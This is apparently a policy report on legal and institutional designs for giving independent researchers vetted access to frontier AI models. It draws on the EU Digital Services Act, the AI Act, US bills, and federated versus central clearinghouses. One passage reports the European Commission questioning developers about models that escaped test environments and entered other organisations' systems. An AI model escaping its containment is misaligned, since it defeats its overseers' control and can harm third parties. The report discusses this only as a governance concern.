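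Demand had looked strong. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), conducted from March to May that year, 103 of the 116 respondents planned to apply within twelve months of the scheme's opening. They expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. Researchers must apply separately for each service, which inflates the application count. The regulator had recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so they were probably keener than most researchers. They also answered before the final rules and guidance were available.

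Applications opened on 29 October 2025. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The survey's respondents alone had expected to submit about nine times as many in a slightly shorter period.

The survey also suggests why so few people applied. Asked what might hold them back, 58% of respondents mentioned funding, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Another 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying these companies. Only 39% had access to the kind of secure computing environment that sensitive data may require. A clearinghouse could address some of these barriers by helping with forms and providing a shared secure facility, but it would need a budget for more than vetting.

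Regulators had not approved any Article 40(4) application by mid-September 2026. By then, even an application submitted on 19 May would have passed its 80 working days, unless the regulator had extended the deadline. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a conference talk on the subject that September by Katrin Weller, a member of the 2023 working group. Regulators examined applications very closely, over several rounds, before they would consider approval. Some applications have been rejected outright. To help others prepare, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed*.

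McNally warned in 2023 that Ireland could become a bottleneck. The delay fits that prediction but doesn't prove it. Bruns says the platforms' data catalogues are still superficial, and researchers are learning an unfamiliar procedure. Other organisations have taken on parts of the missing body's work. GESIS, Weller's institute, now advises applicants, and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks how applications fare.

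Researchers have had more success with public data, for which Article 40(12) leaves the vetting to the platforms, but approval rates vary widely. TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications in a tracker based on researchers' own reports, according to Snurblog. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted 4.7% of requests, a figure from the Commission's decision to fine the company €120 million. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue.

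The companies' own vetting has given some researchers data, while the more independent process has so far given researchers none. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since public data is less sensitive and the rules on it have applied since 2023, but it shows that an independent reviewer can obstruct access as much as a reluctant company can. A clearinghouse would need deadlines that apply even when it is short of staff. Researchers might also need the right to take the clearinghouse, as well as the developer, to court.

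### From datasets to models

Some of these lessons apply to AI models with little change. The contract should be ready before anyone applies, and researchers should be able to see every part that affects them. The chicken-and-egg problem would also recur, because a team can't describe its safeguards in detail until it knows which version of a model it will get and what the interface allows. A clearinghouse could give provisional approval and settle the details afterwards.

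Speed matters more for access to models than for access to platform data. A dataset about last year's election is still useful after a seven-month wait, but a model that a team wanted to test before launch may have been public for months by then. The clearinghouse would have to vet researchers in advance, which the pilot's organisers did not do, so that when a model became available it would only have to decide on access to that model.

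Checking what a company has supplied is also harder with a model than with a dataset. A dataset stays the same once a secure centre has a copy, so researchers can count its records, look for gaps and compare it with what users see. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites such comparisons, which found that platforms' research interfaces left out about half of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. With a released model, researchers could send the same questions to the research version and the public one. But a helpful-only model has no public version, so the clearinghouse would need its own way to confirm which model was answering and to detect whether the developer changed it during a study.

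The clearinghouse also could not easily copy the pilot's use of a neutral data centre. Meta could give CASD a dataset without giving up the core of its business, but a developer that deposited a model's weights would be handing over its most valuable secret.

Privacy should often be simpler to handle for model access than for platform data. Much of the pilot's paperwork existed to protect the people in the data. The political scientists from the previous section, who want to measure how persuasive a model is, could write their own questions and test the model's answers on consenting volunteers. They would need to protect those volunteers, but they wouldn't need the records of millions of users. The EDMO safeguards would become relevant again if the researchers asked for logs of users' conversations.

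Misuse is the larger concern with models. If a dataset leaks, most of the harm falls on the people in it, and the company can reduce that harm beforehand by removing names and grouping ages. Removing a dangerous capability from a model, however, may also remove what the researchers want to study. Reviewers would have to consider what applicants might do with the model, and somebody would have to monitor its use for as long as access lasted.

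The EU's scheme now covers at least one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bruns calls this an odd classification, made because ChatGPT has search functions and the law has no category for large AI platforms. Researchers may now be able to request data about how people use ChatGPT and what risks OpenAI has found. That would help the political scientists find out whether people ask it for political advice. The scheme probably wouldn't let them run a persuasion experiment on an unreleased model, because the regulation's examples are all of data that a company already holds. EDMO's application form for the pilot came closer to what they need, since one type of access it suggested was a "sandbox" on the platform itself, where researchers could run surveys and experiments.

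## Legal basis in national and European law

To let the political scientists run their persuasion experiment, a legislature would probably start by requiring developers to give researchers access. The law would also have to give someone the authority to vet applicants and refuse some of them, because a right open to anyone who claims to do research would admit the thieves and attackers developers worry about. And it would have to protect trade secrets, or developers could fight every request on that ground.

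Researchers need immunity for approved work because safety tests often break a developer's usage policy, and some could fall under criminal hacking laws. The developer also needs immunity in case a customer or business partner sues it for opening its systems. Both sides need a way to appeal. The developer must also face a sanction that is worse for it than the bad publicity it hopes to avoid.

### Five possible bases, weakest first

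| Basis | Duty to give access | Vetting | Trade secrets | Immunity | Appeal | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Moral only | If developers allow it | Needs a separate contract | None | None | Bad publicity |
| Contract | On companies that sign | Yes | Yes | From the signatories' own claims | Arbitration or courts | Damages |
| Condition on procurement or compute | On companies that want the deal | Yes | Yes | As for a contract | As for a contract | Loss of the deal |
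| Executive order | Only where a statute already allows it | By government agencies | Under existing law | From federal prosecution, as a matter of policy | Under existing law | Whatever existing statutes provide |
| Statute | On every covered developer | Yes | Yes | From lawsuits and prosecution | To a court or tribunal | Fines |

The most prominent recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor does not replace independent researchers, and because the accord is voluntary, a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

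Earlier pledges did little for researchers. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Inflection and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. A year later, Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' promises not to take legal action might still be too weak to keep legal risk from deterring research.

A contract is enforceable and can set out most of what a clearinghouse needs, but the developer has to sign it first. In the EDMO pilot, TikTok and the researchers never signed one. A contract also can't protect researchers from people who didn't sign it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges even if the developer had waived its own right to sue.

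Governments can improve their bargaining position by making researcher access a condition of buying a developer's models or of lending it public computing power. This works only if the developer wants the deal. Conditions on public computing power would affect universities and small companies more than frontier developers, which own or rent data centres. Procurement is more promising, and OpenAI has proposed putting conditions on it as part of federal safety policy, but the developer's duty to provide access would end with the contract.

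An executive order can bind companies that have no government contract, but only under powers a legislature has already granted. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, an older statute, to require developers to share safety test results with the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participation under his own order of June 2026 is voluntary. An order could tell federal prosecutors not to prosecute approved researchers, much as the Justice Department did for good-faith security research in 2022, but it couldn't stop a company from suing the researchers.

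Only a statute can supply everything on the list. It can also leave researchers out, as the EU's AI Act does.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act calls the companies behind these models "providers".

*Article 68* provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider. They must publish declarations of interest, keep what they learn confidential and take no instructions from anyone. They warn the AI Office about risks, help it develop tests, and advise it on which models pose "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission appointed 60 experts for two-year terms, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

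Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give facts and reasons, and may include information it gathered on its own initiative. The Commission may investigate after an alert but doesn't have to. Outside researchers could presumably send their findings to panel members, which is about the only route the Act offers them.

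Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. The EU's official expert panel cannot do this itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its own work.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if documents alone don't show whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

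The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators broad access to a model. This can include its weights, the machines that run it, the ability to inspect and change its state during use, and everything the provider's own employees can do. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the interface, so that a developer can't comply by supplying a very slow one. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

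The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This might count against academics who signed an access agreement with a developer the year before, although it doesn't automatically exclude them. A provider can object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence, but the Commission decides whether to accept the objection.

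The political scientists could answer such a call. If the Commission considered persuasion a systemic risk, it might appoint them to measure it. They would then work for the Commission, on a model and a question it chose, and would have to keep sensitive information confidential. These powers all serve enforcement. The four articles give outside researchers no right of their own to apply for access, to appeal if the Commission does nothing, or to publish what they find.

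A European clearinghouse could still reuse much of this. The Commission has already described what deep access includes and how to check an expert's independence and security. Legislators would need to extend that access to approved researchers and let them pursue questions unrelated to enforcement.

### What has happened since August 2026

The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he is a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office. Some requests concerned safety and security, including how companies use external evaluators, and others concerned copyright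 and training data.

On 6 November the Commission, which has the power to inspect model weights, sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

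There seems to be no public report of the Commission demanding access to a model under Article 92. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to move from requests for information to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter came in late November, less than four months after the powers began, so the lack of reported demands may not mean much yet.

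Staff may be a more lasting problem. The AI Office has about 125 employees, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, considers that far too few. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's model Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had severely restricted. A duty in European law may have little effect if another government controls whether the model can be distributed abroad.

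Lawyers and officials also disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. According to Stan, the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that specialists doubted whether it covered the escapes. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the Act can apply during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even on that reading, the Act would probably not help the political scientists, because their model would be behaving normally on the developer's machines a few weeks before launch.

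### An American template, and the proposals of 2026

The best American template for a researcher's right of access is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a social media bill. Senators introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version became law. Researchers would have submitted projects to the National Science Foundation for approval, and platforms would have had to provide data for approved projects, subject to privacy and security safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission could have acted against platforms that refused. The bill would also have protected researchers from some legal claims if they collected information from platforms on their own.

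This division of labour would suit model access fairly well, because the National Science Foundation has long experience of judging research proposals and the Federal Trade Commission has experience of taking companies to court. But the bill's drafters had records in mind, so a version for AI would have to define access to a working model. The reviewers would also need security expertise to judge whether a team could keep a helpful-only model from unauthorised people.

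The main federal blueprints of 2026 concentrate on government testing instead. OpenAI's, from June, would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, before a model is released. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would also have to publish safety reports, which Khan thinks would help researchers scrutinise how developers test their models, but each developer would decide what to redact. The blueprint's idea of safety covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, so it would leave out our team's subject.

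*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers would have to address. It assigns roles to the government, developers and accredited private verifiers. Government examiners would test the models, and the verifiers would join them later if enough good ones existed. Independent research would help the regulator set standards, but the blueprint gives academics no role in the examinations.

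These proposals come from a company and an advocacy group, and Congress has other texts to consider, including the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A sponsor who wanted to help researchers could add the National Science Foundation procedure from the social media bill to a law on government testing.

Individual states might act sooner, but federal law could stop them. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that deal with "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan expects to cause years of litigation. A state clearinghouse could easily end up in that litigation. ARI would let states go further than the federal minimum.

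### Trade secrets, property and speech

Developers would object, with good reason, that researchers might expose trade secrets, and a court can't undo a leak by awarding damages. To address this risk, the EU's rules require the Commission to assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and require the experts to keep information confidential. Many projects need much less access than those experts can get. The political scientists only want to send prompts and read replies, which would reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

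Publication is harder to manage, because the developer could call an embarrassing result a trade secret. Khan suggests that an independent party should rule on contested redactions in OpenAI's proposed safety reports, and that a regulator should hold an unredacted copy. A clearinghouse could handle disputed passages in research papers the same way.

In the United States, developers could also argue that compulsory access takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under that amendment. It held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data after promising to keep it confidential, but not for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A statute should therefore set out the terms of access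 in advance and promise no more secrecy than the clearinghouse can provide.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) is a more difficult precedent for mandatory access. The US Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, even though the right applied only at certain times. A developer might compare researchers using its servers to organisers entering a farm, but the comparison isn't very convincing because researchers who send questions through an interface don't physically enter the developer's property. The Court also said that governments can require access as a condition of a licence or permit, but the US does not license frontier models. Paying the developer its normal price for computing time would further weaken its claim.

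The third objection is that the government would be forcing developers to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made large platforms report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech. An access law would differ because researchers would write the report, and the developer would not have to explain or defend its views.

The objection becomes stronger if the developer has to build something new, such as a helpful-only version. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help unlock a gunman's iPhone, and Apple argued that this would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. It would be safer to limit the duty to versions that already exist. A developer could then escape part of the duty by never making a helpful-only version, but it would lose a useful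 tool for its own safety tests.

In the EU, companies would more likely rely on their rights to property and to conduct a business, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Legislators can limit both if the limits are proportionate.

### An illustrative statute

The six clauses below are illustrative, and no one has proposed them. They assume that the legislature has already named a clearinghouse and defined which developers the law covers. ARI's thresholds would be a reasonable start for that definition. They would cover a developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

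1. A covered developer must give an approved research team the access described in the clearinghouse's order, by the date in that order and at the developer's normal price. This applies to every existing version of any model that its customers or its own staff use.
2. The clearinghouse approves or refuses teams and projects under published criteria, and gives written reasons within 30 working days. It may not refuse a project because the results might embarrass a developer.
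3. A developer may ask for stricter conditions to protect a trade secret, but may not refuse access on that ground. Researchers must keep trade secrets confidential and may publish everything else, unless the clearinghouse asks them to wait while the developer fixes a dangerous weakness.
4. Nobody may sue, prosecute or suspend researchers for work that stays within their approval. Nobody may sue a developer for giving access that the clearinghouse ordered.
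5. Developers and applicants may appeal to a named court within ten working days. Applicants may also appeal if the clearinghouse misses its deadline. An order remains in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.
6. A developer that refuses, delays or degrades access must pay a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover.

The deadlines are placeholders, and the fine uses the AI Act's percentage. Clause 5 would probably cause the most argument. If every appeal suspended access, a developer could keep researchers out until after the launch just by appealing. If access always continued, a developer with a good case might lose a secret before the court heard the case. Emergency orders against dangerous models raise a similar problem in ARI's blueprint, where they would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. For research access,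 the court could let the team send prompts while the appeal was pending but withhold deeper access, such as access to the weights.

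## One central broker or many accredited ones

Under the illustrative statute, a single clearinghouse would act as a central broker. It would vet every team, approve or refuse it, and hold all the agreements with developers. A legislature could instead set up a federated scheme, in which a supervisor accredits universities, research institutes and non-profits, and each accredited provider admits its own researchers.

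If a central broker turned down the political scientists' persuasion study, they could appeal but would have nowhere else to apply. In a federated scheme, they would probably apply to their own university first and, if it refused, try another provider. Someone who wanted the model for a disinformation campaign could also try another provider after being refused.

### A key for each university

Longpre and colleagues proposed a version of the federated scheme in 2024. A developer would give each partner organisation its own API key, a code that identifies where requests come from. The organisation would decide which researchers in its network could use the key, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to that key. The developer would have fewer applications to read, but could still see which partner a suspicious request came from.

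They mention that the University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. They suggest the National AI Research Resource for a pilot, which could also help choose the first partners, including universities abroad and non-profits such as AI2, EleutherAI and MLCommons.

This plan has no independent supervisor. Developers would still choose their partners, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers might pick very few or leave out the more critical organisations. A developer that disliked the political scientists' subject could no longer reject their project, but it could decline to make their university a partner.

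The plan was also meant for models already open to the public. It would protect researchers from account suspension when their tests break the usage policy. It would not give them a helpful-only model, though Longpre and colleagues consider this protection a precondition for earlier or deeper access. Delegation is easier to defend for public models, because a dangerous person whom a university approves by mistake could have opened an ordinary account anyway.

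An appendix adds a second check. Researchers register their project in advance, giving their affiliation, timeline and the sensitive topics they expect to touch. If the developer's systems flag an unregistered account, the developer can suspend it. If the account is registered, staff check whether the institution is recognised, whether the prompts fit the registered topic and dates, and whether the researcher has followed the rules on reporting vulnerabilities. The developer can still suspend an account that passes, but must contact the organisation and explain why. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about 30 days.

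Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out the vast majority of malicious actors, partly because the developer could ask a department head whether the organisation stands by the work. That seems right for outsiders who pose as academics, but the measure would do less to stop a real academic with bad intentions or a thief using a student's credentials.

Sharing a key also has a drawback that the proposal doesn't discuss. If the developer revokes the key after one person misuses it, everyone else in that network loses access too. A university with hundreds of researchers on one key might refuse controversial projects for this reason, even before considering who would be liable for any damage.

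### What each structure does well

The best argument for a central broker is probably its bargaining power, which the few academics who negotiated with TikTok in the EDMO pilot lacked. A broker that represented every researcher in a country could refuse a bad clause, and a developer that walked away would lose its whole research programme rather than one team. Ten separate providers would find this harder, since the developer could sign with whichever one accepted the weakest terms.

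A single office would also apply one standard, so similar projects would be more likely to get the same answer. It would see every application, which might help it notice when a group applied repeatedly under different project titles. It would have only one set of credentials and secure machines to protect.

The security argument for a single broker is weaker than it looks. If any office has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach among ten offices is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the researchers' accounts. The expected number of exposed accounts is therefore the same as with one office. For confidential research plans, ten small leaks may be no worse than one enormous leak. Ten offices are worse if a thief needs only one account to do serious harm, which could well be true of a helpful-only model.

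The most obvious advantage of federation is speed. The EDMO pilot stalled partly because both applications depended on the same Irish regulator. In a federation, if one accredited university is short of staff, the others can keep working.

Providers can also specialise. A political science institute already knows what an ordinary persuasion experiment looks like, while a general office might be alarmed by a request to generate thousands of political messages. A security institute would be a better judge of the cyberattack team from the first section.

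A central broker's mistakes could also affect every researcher who needs access. Its staff might be too cautious, come under government pressure, or grow too close to the few developers they deal with every week. With several brokers, a bad decision or outside influence at one doesn't close off a whole subject to researchers.

### What ten applications do to the error rate

Being able to apply again helps both good and bad applicants. Suppose each provider admits 2% of dangerous applicants and refuses 20% of good ones. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for model access.

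If ten providers decide independently and each rejects a dangerous applicant 98% of the time, the chance that at least one admits that applicant is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If each wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all ten do so is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

| Rule | Dangerous applicants admitted | Good applicants shut out |
|---|---|---|
| One application | 2% | 20% |
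| Two applications, independent decisions | 4% | 4% |
| Three applications, independent decisions | 6% | 0.8% |
| Ten applications, independent decisions | 18% | Almost none |
| Ten providers, but one refusal binds them all | 2% | 20% |
| Two applications, second provider sees the first refusal | 3% | 10% |
| Ten applications, half of the errors shared | 11% | 10% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third applications. The next seven help almost no honest researchers but triple the share of dangerous applicants who get in. Honest researchers are also more likely to give up after a refusal or two, while someone planning an attack may have the patience to apply everywhere. A limit of two or three applications would therefore make sense.

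To enforce a limit, providers need a shared register of refusals. Its effect on the error rates depends on how they use it. If one refusal binds every provider, each applicant effectively gets one decision, and the error rates return to 2% and 20%. A good researcher refused by a strict first reviewer is then shut out everywhere, which defeats much of the purpose of having ten providers.

Providers could instead see earlier refusals and still decide for themselves. Suppose the second provider is more careful with applicants the first one refused, and admits only 1% of the dangerous ones and half of the good ones. If each applicant can apply twice, about 3% of dangerous applicants get in and 10% of good ones are kept out. The register would have to track institutions and projects as well as names, because otherwise a group could send a different member each time.

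The assumption that providers decide independently is also doubtful. They would read the same CVs and references, and might consult the same few experts. If they all made the same mistakes, applying to ten providers would have the same result as applying to one.

Providers' errors probably overlap in part. Suppose 1% of dangerous applicants have a cover story that fools every provider, and 10% of good applicants have something that leads every provider to reject them, such as not having a university post. If the remaining errors are independent, and each provider's overall error rates are still 2% and 20%, then after applying to ten providers, about 11% of dangerous applicants get access and 10% of good ones remain without it. That is roughly half the extra danger and half the benefit of fully independent decisions. The good researchers who remain without access are the unusual ones, whom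 a choice of providers was supposed to help most.

An average can also hide one careless provider. If nine providers admit 1% of dangerous applicants and the tenth admits 11%, the average is still 2%. But a dangerous applicant who finds out which provider is careless has an 11% chance of admission with a single application, so the supervisor needs to check providers individually.

### Accreditation in official statistics

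Government statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because researchers want census, tax and business records that could identify people or companies. In the UK, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the UK Statistics Authority accredit the organisations that prepare the data and provide secure access to it. The authority also accredits researchers and their projects. Several organisations run secure facilities under one set of rules.

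Universities host many of the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers use confidential records in secure rooms or through secure connections, but the government agencies responsible for the data approve the projects. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first recognises a research institution and then considers each proposal from its researchers. The national statistics office that supplied the records must also agree.

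These systems show that separate institutions can work under common security rules. They are weaker evidence for letting providers choose the researchers, since none of the three leaves the final decision on a project to the applicant's own university. A university benefits when its staff succeed, and it might also depend on grants from the developer they want to study.

Eurostat's last step would be risky to copy, because developers, unlike statistics offices, have product launches to protect.

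### The new licences for auditors

California and members of Congress have recently worked on laws and bills to accredit private organisations that audit AI. These measures do not cover access brokers and would not help an independent academic get access to a model, but they do show what a supervisor might require of the organisations it accredits and when it might revoke their accreditation.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending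 their designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO.

A second law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. A model access scheme could similarly publish a list of providers and let rejected applicants complain about them.

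The federal drafts go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license IVOs, renew their licences periodically and charge fees to IVOs and large developers to cover its costs. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would assign licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO and give it timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. An IVO could subcontract part of the work but would remain fully responsible for it.

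The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule is its most useful part for a clearinghouse. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make the fix. A similar rule could protect a university that noticed a researcher's suspicious activity and reported it promptly. Without such a defence, providers would have good reason to admit only well-known professors.

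Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a law can. That may be true, but competition can also make verifiers more lenient, since each developer chooses which licensed IVO to hire. The same problem arises when applicants choose their own access provider. The bill partly addresses the problem for IVOs by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. A supervisor of access providers could likewise reopen some of their decisions.

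None of this has produced results yet. California's deadlines are still ahead. The FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor hoped for one in November.

### Common rules with separate reviewers

The two structures can be combined. The clearinghouse would negotiate one standard agreement with every developer, set the admission criteria and keep the register, while accredited providers did most of the vetting. With six developers and ten providers, this would take 16 contracts with the clearinghouse instead of 60 between individual developers and providers.

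Under this arrangement, the political scientists would apply to an accredited institute that knew their field, preferably not their own department. The institute would vet the team and its project, then send its decision to the clearinghouse, which would check for earlier refusals and issue credentials. The developer would have agreed in advance to accept approved teams. Each researcher would need a separate credential rather than a shared university key, so that one person's misuse didn't shut out their colleagues.

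The number of reviewers could depend on the risk. One provider's approval should be enough for ordinary prompts to a released model, but a helpful-only model might require two. If the two providers decided independently, with the same invented error rates, together they would wrongly admit only 0.04% of dangerous applicants. They would also reject 36% of good ones, which is hard to justify except for the most dangerous access. If half of their errors were shared, as in the earlier example, the second review would only reduce dangerous admissions from 2% to about 1%. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence, perhaps by interviewing applicants instead of rereading their forms.

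The clearinghouse could also estimate the error rates by sending the same made-up applications to several providers. Some applications would describe plausible researchers, and others would have forged references or an implausible purpose. The results would show which providers were careless or too strict, and how often different providers made the same mistakes.

The hybrid fails if developers can still veto individual providers, because they can then exclude those critical of them, as Longpre and colleagues feared. It also fails if the clearinghouse repeats every review, because applicants then have to wait for two reviews. Under the Digital Services Act, a second national regulator may repeat the first one's review in this way.

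A system of many accredited brokers also works poorly for researchers without an accredited institution. Every provider may prefer its own staff to a freelance investigator or a small non-profit, so the clearinghouse would have to vet these applicants itself or require some providers to take outsiders.

There may also be too few good providers at the start. If only two organisations qualify, and both rely on the same handful of experts, the scheme has the drawbacks of federation without much independent judgement. It would be safer for the clearinghouse to vet the first applicants itself and accredit providers later, once it has enough decided cases to test them on.

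## Vetting applicants and staffing the body

If a clearinghouse vets its first applicants itself, it needs a procedure and staff, but the published proposals contain little detail on either. Liang and colleagues describe a short written proposal and at least three reviewers. Harrington and Vermeulen ask for sufficient resources and a diverse group of experts, but give no numbers. Developers' programmes are more specific, so a clearinghouse could borrow many of their questions.

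### Identity, affiliation and conflicts of interest

Applicants would first prove who they are and who employs them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for life-science organisations, also requires proof that the person completing it is authorised to act for the organisation. An administrator can check these details without knowing much about AI, but should look up the employer's contact details independently, since an impostor can supply a false phone number.

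Deciding which employers qualify is harder. EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act define a research organisation as a university, institute or other non-profit or public-interest body whose main goal is research, or teaching that involves research. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this definition may exclude groups that also do advocacy, which are more likely to employ people who study social impact. A digital rights group that wanted to repeat the political scientists' persuasion study might therefore be rejected before anyone read its method. The clearinghouse could instead admit such groups on condition that they register their method in advance and publish the results whatever the outcome.

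Applicants would then disclose their funders, recent employers, shares and contracts, and a staff lawyer would decide whether any of these matter. Someone who depends on the developer's money may judge its model too leniently, and someone paid by a rival may want its secrets. But banning everyone with such ties would probably exclude many of the people who know these models best, so publishing the ties will often have to be enough. Reviewers should make the same disclosures, because they may be competing with the applicants or hoping for a job at the developer.

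### Competence

The political scientists would have to show that they can run experiments on volunteers and send thousands of prompts through an interface. A reviewer from their field can judge the first skill, and a model engineer can judge the second. But a hurried reviewer may look only at the name of the university. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI chose its GPT-4 testers by prior research or experience. That standard can also favour people who already hold good posts.

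Participants in Anthropic's researcher programme must still follow the company's usage policy. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), however, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for an exemption.

A practical test would be fairer. Applicants could run a small pilot on a public model and submit the code and results, which reviewers would read without seeing names or employers. The clearinghouse should offer credits to teams that can't afford a pilot. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, the company especially wants to subsidise researchers with limited resources, but it invites applications only from countries where it offers its API. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches AI for Science grant program* reports that Anthropic's science grants also exclude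 some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Researchers in excluded countries would be ineligible for these programmes however competent they were.

### Tying eligibility to an institution or a project

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that gave academics access to AI models or computing power in September 2026. Nine stated eligibility criteria, and five accepted only certain types of institution. The sample is small and mostly American, and AI models classified the terms, though two separate passes agreed on both figures.

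One of the stricter examples is OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Applicants request the form from their account representative, so a researcher whose employer isn't a customer can't get it. Anthropic uses both kinds of rule. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted seats, which Lavinda describes as for verified research groups, and more free credits for researchers with ambitious projects.

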